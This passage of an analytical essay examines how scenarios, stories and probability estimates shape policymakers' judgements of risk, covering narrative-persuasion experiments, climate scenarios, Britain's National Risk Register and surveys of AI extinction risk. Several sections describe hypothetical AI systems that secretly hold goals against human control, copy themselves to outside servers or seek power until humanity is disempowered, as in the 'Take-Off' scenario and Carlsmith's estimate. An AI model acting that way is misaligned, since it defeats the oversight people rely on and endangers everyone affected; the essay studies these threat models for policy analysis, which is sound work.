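All the groups started with about the same estimates, but the newcomers finished higher than people who knew the subject well. This gives some reason to doubt that the newcomers had merely lacked arguments the others already knew, because then they should have started lower and caught up. They may have heard the case for alarm before learning the best objections to it. The groups are too small to settle this.

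### Writing yourself into a scenario

A personalised scenario might have more effect than a talk written for everyone. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write a story about how a possible future event affects their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening in which the event begins to affect them and, as they write, suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

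The researchers ran one experiment on science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on satellite security, with 894. In each, about a third of the people used the system to write about the risk. They imagined a medical appointment delayed 14 months by funding cuts in the first experiment, and a cyberattack on satellites in the second. The rest either read an expert's story on the same general subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In the table, a difference of 1 equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.

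| Effect of the As-If Machine on | Science funding, compared with expert story | Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | Satellites, compared with expert story | Satellites, compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | +0.36 | +0.80 | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Support for the policy | +0.16 | +0.10 (within chance) | +0.54 | +0.67 |

The system made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but it clearly increased policy support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect this is because people had more settled views on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes to it. If that is right, a similar story about AI catastrophe might sway people whose views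 on AI haven't settled, but the researchers didn't test one.

The main outcomes also didn't include people's estimates of likelihood. The questions about closeness were whether people could imagine the effects and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Someone could answer yes to both and still think an attack on satellites had a 1% chance. The experiments therefore can't show whether the system made people overestimate the risk, although Tversky and Kahneman's results are a reason to worry that it might.

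Participants' complaints help explain how such stories fail. In the science experiment, many people said the 14-month wait helped them imagine the problem, but many others thought it was unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, people most often complained that the stories were implausible, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. About a sixth of the complaints about the satellite stories were that they didn't explain how an attack would cause the disruption, or how better security could prevent it.

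A risk can feel closer to people without making them more willing to act on it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,654 American parents two accounts of the climate in 2050, one bad and one good. Some parents read a factual report, and others read AI-written letters presented as coming from a stranger or their own child in the future. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to a tree-planting charity. It made no difference which of the two the letter came from.

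In this experiment, the stories in the letters made the desirable future seem less likely but didn't change people's support for a policy. The researchers analysed only parents who had read both accounts, and more of these were in the group that read the report (659, compared with 515 and 480 in the groups that read letters). The parents who remained in each group may therefore have differed in ways that affected the results.

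### Remembering the story and forgetting the number

All of these experiments measured people's reactions soon after the message, but a legislator may not vote on a bill until months after a briefing. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, tracked people's reactions over a single day. Its main results, taken from *Why market narratives survive being proven wrong*, an article on the investment website TEBI, are average effects on people's beliefs in percentage points.

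| Information | Effect at once | Effect a day later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 21.76 | 5.93 | 73% |
| Story | 18.19 | 12.28 | 32% |

The statistic had more effect at first, but by the next day the story had about twice as much, probably because people remembered it better. After a day, 62% could correctly recall a story, but only 29% could recall a statistic. Remembering a story's setting, characters or causes can bring back the rest of it, while a lone number comes with far fewer reminders.

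*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), the meta-analysis that Winett and colleagues cited, provides evidence over longer periods. Each of its 14 studies compared a story with a message that argued from reasons and evidence. The average follow-up was 62 days, not two weeks as Winett and colleagues reported, and the longest was 180 days.

Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at the follow-up. The two figures differ by no more than chance would easily explain. An advantage of 0.14 is small. The average person who received a story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who received the other kind of message, where 50% would mean no advantage.

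One kind of message can keep its advantage over the other even as people drift back towards their old views, if both lose influence at the same rate. Oschatz and Marker think this is roughly what happens. In the one-day experiment, however, the gap changed a great deal. The results may differ because Oschatz and Marker's comparison messages were things like brochures and educational videos, which give people more to remember than a lone statistic does.

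The advantage was also clearer for some outcomes than for others. Stories did better at changing attitudes and intentions, and at the follow-up they also had slightly more effect on behaviour. For beliefs, the advantage was 0.02 at first and 0.11 later, and both differences could be due to chance. Stories may still change beliefs, even if they do so no more effectively than plain arguments. Braddock and Dillard, in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), combined 37 studies and found a modest correlation (0.17) between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it.

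All but two of the studies that Oschatz and Marker analysed were about health, where a message might encourage cancer screening. People can act on such advice themselves, and they will hear about the subject again from doctors and relatives. Neither is true of most warnings about AI catastrophe.

### Why a memorable belief can be wrong

If people forget stories and statistics at different rates, their judgement can change overnight without new evidence. Suppose an official thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, then hears a story that makes it seem more likely and a statistic that makes it seem less likely. If the two effects simply add together and match the averages Graeber and colleagues found, the official's estimate falls to about 46% at first. By the next day it rises to about 56%, because the official has forgotten more of the statistic than of the story.

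The new estimate is better only if the story was the better evidence. A story's characters, setting and causes make it easy to remember, whether or not it is true or typical. For example, an official might hear the 2028 story about the man with the virus, then learn that novices in Active Site's trial did no better with language models than without them. A day later, the official is more likely to remember the man than the trial's percentages, and so may overestimate how much the models helped in the trial. But if the official forgets a sound 1.5% estimate and remembers from the story that some suppliers don't check their customers, the official has still learned something true and useful.

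Corrections don't fully solve the problem. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked people to rate invented companies from 0 to 100, starting from 50. Participants saw an analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a short persuasive story supporting it. The researchers then told some of them that the information was irrelevant to the company, so their ratings should have gone back to 50.

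According to TEBI, ratings stayed about 1 point from 50 after a recommendation alone and 4.2 points from 50 after a recommendation with a story. This small effect persisted even when the researchers told people beforehand that the information was worthless, and many participants who knew that a story had influenced them still failed to correct for it.

Musolff and colleagues also found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false figures, even though the beliefs formed after stories were less accurate. This is another reason not to treat the increase in confidence at Harvard as a sign of accuracy.

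The lingering effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the persuasive stories with neutral ones. A mistaken scenario might therefore do less lasting damage if an adviser describes its steps in plain language, without heroes, villains or a moral. But the participants were judging invented companies for small sums of money, and a story about a deadly epidemic may be hard to make neutral even in plain language.

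## Climate scenarios without odds and a British risk register with them

Governments have planned with plainly worded scenarios for decades. Climate scientists have mostly published scenarios without probabilities, while the British government attaches a rough probability to those in its national risk register. Officials have used both formats long enough to show how each can mislead them.

### "Equally sound" futures

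In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers had produced them with six computer models, using different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC used six of the scenarios to illustrate the range and called these "equally sound". It declined to call any scenario the most likely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that governments must know how likely warming is before they can fight it. In his view, scientists should estimate what can happen and how probable it is, and politicians should then decide which risks are acceptable. If scientists leave out the probabilities, politicians, who know less about the subject, have to guess them. The IPCC's projections for 2100 ran from 1.4°C to 5.8°C of warming. A government planning sea defences would treat the top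 of that range very differently at a 1% chance than at a 20% chance.

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, but a society's future happens only once and depends on choices people haven't yet made. They feared that experts' guesses would look like measurements and hide how little anyone knew.

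The first of these arguments resembles Gigerenzer's point that a statement about Linda alone has no probability, so people can't misjudge it. If we accepted this argument, nobody could give odds on a war or an AI catastrophe either. The argument about choices is better, but it doesn't rule out conditional probabilities. The IPCC's scenarios already assumed that governments would adopt no new climate policies, so experts could have estimated how likely each was on that assumption.

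Other scientists soon supplied the missing odds. Wigley (2001), working with Sarah Raper, treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming between 1990 and 2100 would fall between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. This supports Schneider's practical point, because somebody has to weight the scenarios before anyone can plan with them. But weighting them equally is also a judgement. If the IPCC's modellers had written twice as many coal-heavy scenarios, the calculated chance of extreme warming would have risen without any new evidence.

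### How a high-emissions pathway became the forecast

Climate researchers later adopted four standard pathways, which also had no probabilities attached. Each is named after the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, so the highest, RCP8.5, stands for 8.5 watts per square metre.

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that many scientists, policymakers and journalists had misread RCP8.5. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but it had become known as "business as usual". Reaching RCP8.5 would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters thought warming would be about 3°C under existing policies, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

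The mistake was easy to make because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways whose designers had assumed no climate policy. Readers who wanted to know what would happen if governments did nothing therefore turned to it. Officials who did so mistook a worst case for a reference case, and studies of "business as usual" damage reinforced the error.

Not everyone agreed that there was an error. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climatologist Michael Mann objected to the commentary and contrasted its 3°C with the 3–5°C typically cited from earlier IPCC projections. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but didn't think it would achieve much.

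Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and they thought it the best match for existing policies until the middle of the century. They defended this view in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters: RCP8.5 is neither problematic nor misleading* (2020). The close match is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020, but it is better support for using RCP8.5 to study the next few decades.

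This dispute was largely about a probability that RCP8.5's designers had never stated. In 2021, after the pathway had been standard for about a decade, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios as low because of changes in the energy sector.

### Asking what would follow

Some climate scientists still leave probabilities out on purpose, for a different reason. In a 2018 article in *Climatic Change*, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described a "storyline" as a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded or a future one might. (The IPCC had used the word in 2000 for its accounts of social and economic change.) The researchers ask what would cause the event, whether those causes are plausible and what would follow, without estimating how likely the event is.

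For example, a city might want to know what its last great flood would look like in a warmer world. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the same storm in a climate 2°C warmer could carry about 14% more. Engineers can estimate the extra rain and check which pumping stations would fail. They can do this without knowing how often such a storm will come, which climate models predict poorly for a single city.

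Shepherd and colleagues argue that this suits how people think about risk, since they respond more readily to events than to probabilities. It also lets planners start from a weak point, such as a hospital on low ground, and work back to the weather that would flood it. But responding more readily to events is also a danger, because a storyline gives the consequences on the assumption that the event happens. The forecasters in Istanbul seem to have gone wrong by anchoring on such a conditional judgement. The engineers can safely use the storyline to find out which pumps would fail, but the city also needs some idea of how often the storm will come before it decides whether to spend money on new pumps or a new school.

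### A pandemic in the National Risk Register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It was first published in 2008, and Labour, coalition and Conservative governments have continued it. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

The UK's 2026 National Risk Register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then score its impact from 1 to 5 and its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the results.

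Risk 56 is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. Officials assume that up to half the population falls ill, rate the impact as catastrophic (a score of 5) and put the likelihood at 5–25% over five years (a score of 4). The only other risk with the same two scores is a failure of the water supply.

The scenario's death toll comes from a few assumptions. The Cabinet Office, which runs the register, assumed in an earlier edition that 4% of those with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. If half of about 67 million people fell ill, 1.34 million would need hospital care and roughly 840,000 would die. Both figures match those given for the 2025 register in the health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. They apply to an "unmitigated" pandemic, in which nobody acts to slow the disease. An official can change one assumption and see the effect. If 1% of those with symptoms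 died, for instance, the toll would be about 335,000.

It's less clear whether the 5–25% is the chance of any pandemic or of the worst-case scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, estimates the chance of the worst-case scenario. The two chances should differ, because most pandemics would be milder. The world has had five respiratory pandemics since 1918, which implies about a 20% chance of one in any five years. Only two of them, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, were comparable to the scenario, which implies about 9%. Both figures fall within the 5–25% band, so the ambiguity matters little here. It could matter more for a danger that is usually minor but very occasionally disastrous.

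Comparing risks also requires care because the assessment periods differ. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over only two, because threats from people can change quickly. If an accidental laboratory leak and a deliberate release each had a 1.5% chance per year of starting an epidemic, the leak would have about a 7% chance over five years, which scores 4, and the release about a 3% chance over two years, which scores 3. The leak would therefore rank higher even though both were equally likely each year.

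### The wrong pandemic

Before 2020 the register correctly identified a pandemic as a major risk but focused on the wrong disease. An older edition of the classified assessment, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has published as an exhibit, had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. The influenza scenario was very large, while the 2017 public register's scenario for a new infectious disease involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

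According to the Cabinet Office, the government concentrated on influenza because planners assumed that a plan for it would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. Such a plan would have worked for some things, such as storing bodies or keeping services running with many staff off sick. But influenza spreads so fast that planners expected to cope with its effects more than to stop it, and they did little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns.

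The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences. A range is not much use unless it covers different kinds of event. The older assessment had already included an upper and lower range around its influenza scenario, but that range covered only influenza.

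The register drew attention to pandemics and gave officials a reasonable belief about the chance of one, which are two of the four outcomes a warning can have. But it also gave them a poor idea of what the pandemic would be like, and their policies followed that scenario rather than the probability. Better-calibrated probabilities would not have corrected this. Kaplan and Garrick's last category, "other", might have, if planners had treated it as a real but unnamed disease and asked what would help against it.

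The Cabinet Office has since replaced the influenza scenario with a broader one that doesn't specify how the disease spreads. This is an improvement, although risk 56 still rests on a single assumption that half of people fall ill. The guide warns that the true share could be higher or lower.

Listing a risk in the register doesn't guarantee that the government will prepare for it either. Severe space weather, which can disrupt flights, power and satellites, has been listed since 2011, and in 2025 the government put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. In March 2026 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the government had incomplete knowledge of the plans for this risk and had done only limited testing of them.

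### Where AI appears

The register treats AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The government classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuous, long-term challenge, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Only "acute" risks, which are sudden events, get a worst-case scenario with a likelihood band.

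The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It uses workshops and scenarios, on the grounds that probabilistic assessments work less well for systemic, lasting problems. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and an arms race between countries. It also links AI to an acute risk, that people could use it to design biological weapons. The entry gives no likelihood or impact score and doesn't discuss AI systems escaping human control.

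A loss of control could be as sudden as a power cut, so it isn't clear why it should count as chronic. A parliamentary question in February 2026 was about whether the next register would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied by pointing to the chronic analysis and said the technology department's separate AI risk register did include them. He didn't say how likely that department thought they were. The guide to the July edition still describes AI as a chronic risk, and none of the additions it describes concerns a loss of control.

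The government has published detailed AI scenarios elsewhere, again without odds. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials first made in 2023. The original team chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how well people can control it, and set two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version uses six uncertainties and still has five scenarios.

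In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI does little for economic growth. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has secretly acquired goals that conflict with human control, and an arms race leads people to dismiss the warning signs and put the system in charge of critical systems. The report excludes estimates of likelihood on the grounds that calculating probabilities cannot remove deep uncertainty.

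Grübler and Nakicenovic would probably approve of these scenarios. But readers could treat one of them as the expected outcome, as people did with RCP8.5. The report sorts them by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and "continues" sounds like the default, though the report never calls it the likeliest. Readers also shouldn't assume that each scenario has a one-in-five chance, because experts picked them partly for their variety.

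AI risks can be given numbers in the register's style, but doing so brings its own problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, reports a survey in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

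If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. They surely overlap, since one disaster could count under several headings. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than a million deaths. But asking about 24 dangers one at a time is the kind of procedure that made doctors' estimates add up to 164%. An expert with no firm view might also spread the points fairly evenly, which would put about 20% on catastrophe simply because the scale has five levels.

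### Breaking a scenario into questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic, a researcher on strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock, whose scenario exercises had inflated experts' estimates, propose a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. They write that scenario planners and forecasters usually distrust each other. Planners think the future is too open for probabilities, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds if the questions are precise enough. They suggest that planners write several contrasting scenarios, then work backwards from each to a cluster of questions about events that should happen earlier if that future is coming.

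Each question needs a date and a clear answer. *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a presentation to the Treasurers Roundtable, calls this the clairvoyance test. In its example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" fails because even somebody who could see the future might not know how to answer it. One answer reveals little about a whole scenario, but the answers to a varied set of questions can show which future is becoming more likely.

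To use Take-Off, for example, an official first has to turn it into an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030 while its developers have lost control of at least one leading system. Suppose the official gives this a 10% chance, then chooses three indicators and estimates how likely each would be if the outcome were coming and if it were not. The percentages below are invented.

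| Indicator | Chance if the outcome is coming | Chance if it is not | New estimate after "yes" | New estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, METR reports that an AI can complete 2,000-hour software tasks half the time | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| By 30 June 2028, a developer confirms that a leading system copied itself to an outside server without permission | 20% | 5% | 31% | 9% |
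| By 31 December 2028, the United States and China sign an agreement on safety standards for the most advanced AI | 5% | 15% | 4% | 11% |

The new estimates come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" on the first indicator is twice as likely if the outcome is coming as if it isn't (60% against 30%), so the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

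The official would learn almost nothing from a threshold of 100 hours for that indicator, because AI would probably pass it in most futures. METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace it would reach about 1,700 hours by the end of 2027. With a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a working year, a "yes" would mean that progress had at least kept up with a very fast trend. The question also needs a rule for how to resolve it if METR can no longer measure such long tasks.

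The second indicator, a confirmed escape, would triple the estimate. Two years without one would barely lower it, partly because the system in Take-Off hides what it is doing, so officials should take little reassurance from such a period. The third indicator, an agreement, would lower the estimate by making an uncontrolled arms race less likely.

If the first answer is "yes" and the other two are "no", the estimate rises from 10% to about 17%. If AI passes the threshold, a system escapes and there is no agreement, it rises to about 50%. These estimates assume that the indicators are otherwise unrelated. But fast progress might make an escape more likely, and counting both at full strength would then exaggerate the change.

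The main advantage over hearing the story alone is that the official decides in advance how much each piece of news should matter. Colleagues can also challenge each figure separately. Someone who thinks 2,000-hour tasks are just as likely without a loss of control can change the 30% to 60%, so that the first indicator no longer affects the estimate. Forecasters can also predict the indicators, and their Brier scores will be available within about two years.

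Those scores would not test the most important numbers, though. A forecaster may predict METR's results very well and still be wrong about what they imply for human control. A cluster can make an official's reasoning consistent and open to inspection, but it can't show that the 60% and the 30% were right.

By 2026, British officials had most of what they needed for the combination Scoblic and Tetlock proposed. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the earlier AI scenarios to test their policies, and it recommends the new ones for contingency planning and early warning. Its report also cites METR's measurements as one guide to how fast AI is progressing. But the office chose to leave out likelihoods, so the result is scenario planning alone. A department that spots a warning sign from the Take-Off scenario will be able to match it to that scenario,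 but the report gives it no initial probability to revise.

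## Extinction warnings and expert percentages put to lawmakers

An official who wanted a starting probability for the Take-Off scenario could find dozens of published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, ranging from under 0.01% to 99.9%. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", though their definitions of doom vary.

### Where the percentages come from

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the most widely cited figure, which comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A random subset of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

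Forecasting tournaments give lower figures. In the 2022 tournament Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't show which group to trust.

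| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

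The people in the last row mostly chose their careers because they were worried, so their median says little about experts in general.

Individual estimates vary even more. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun at below 0.01%, a gap of at least a thousandfold.

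However, they weren't all estimating the same outcome. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for a ban, Bengio's 20% was the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave 10–25% as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which doesn't necessarily mean that everybody dies.

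The figures that circulated in autumn 2026 are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could agree with both Hubinger and Williams.

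An aide who asks chatbots for the figure will get much more consistent answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk notes that the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the published surveys, and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

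### What the wording does to the answer

The 2023 survey in effect repeated the Istanbul experiment. A different random group, of 661 researchers, estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general, and their mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the estimates for it should have been no higher. The medians had differed in the same way in 2022. As with the invasion of Poland, naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate.

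The form of the answer can matter far more. In a related study, researchers told college graduates about some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of other graduates who answered in percentages.

In *FAQ*, a defence of her survey of researchers, Katja Grace doubts that this effect changes her results much. She knows of only one time it has been observed. She argues that somebody who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, although they had presumably come across other small risks.

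Other critics object to asking for a probability at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people worried about extinction. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

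O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, using an open question to ask what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want.

These results don't contradict a median of 5%. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. A minister who hears only the 5% might think extinction preoccupies the field, while one who hears only the 3% might think hardly any researchers take it seriously. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4% of the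 people they invited, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, which makes their sample less reliable in that respect. Both surveys are more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of these percentages come without reasoning an official could check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the outcome into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

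| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
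| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An estimate broken into steps is much more useful than a bare 5%. An official who disagrees with the total can identify which step they dispute, and one who gives the third step an 80% chance, leaving the others unchanged, will get a total of about 10%. Some steps also correspond to decisions a government could make, such as what testing to require before companies release a system.

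The usual objection is that such a calculation makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that Soares presented at Harvard, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of getting through all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

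People hesitate to say 95% about anything uncertain, so each step lowers the final estimate a little more than it should. They also forget how much they would learn if the earlier steps happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people would probably be bad at controlling it, which would make the later steps more likely. The list also leaves out any catastrophe that happens in another way.

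Small changes to Carlsmith's figures have a large effect on his overall estimate. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases it from 5% to 12%, while lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The conjunction rule still holds, though people tend to forget it when they hear the steps told as a story. Advisers who multiply the probabilities of the steps may therefore understate a risk that their listeners would overstate after hearing the same steps as a story. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the outcome directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ by much.

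### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can score their forecasts of extinction in time to learn whose judgement to trust.

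They also argue on political grounds that governments owe people reasons for restricting what citizens do, and that a number based on a few people's intuitions isn't much of a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

Grace answers that governments can't avoid such guesses, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Suppose a rule would cost £1 billion and cut the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.1%. A ministry that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that or the rule wouldn't work, even if nobody has written down a number.

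An official still needs some idea of which side of this threshold the risk falls on, but a rough range can be enough. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above 0.1%, so the official doesn't have to choose between them. If the rule cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 1% and the official would have to choose. On LeCun's figure, the rule would not be justified at either cost.

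The median estimates exclude a risk near zero, but the individual answers don't, since at least one researcher in twenty gave 0%. Defenders of the estimates also say that the whole range excludes such a risk, however wide it is. Whether a risk is near zero also depends on the period. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% is just under 0.2% for any five years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.02%. Both would fall into the lowest likelihood band of Britain's National Risk Register, which can make them look close to zero, but the register's impact score stops at 5, even for extinction.

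The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Grace doesn't want governments to act on the exact figures either, and thinks the figures should mostly prompt more thorough study. The surveys are good evidence that some serious researchers are worried, but they can't support a policy that would be right if the risk were 5% and wrong if it were 2%.

### A sentence without a number

The most influential warning about extinction contained no percentage. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement included no mechanism, date or policy either, so people with very different estimates of the risk could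 agree with it.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in an October speech, in which he also told people they needn't lose sleep over the risk for now. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety the following week and set up a government institute to test AI models. The statement may have helped prompt these steps, but Sunak was already paying attention, since he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it came out.

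Listeners also have to guess at the mechanism when a warning doesn't give one. At a Senate hearing two weeks before the statement, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his remark that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

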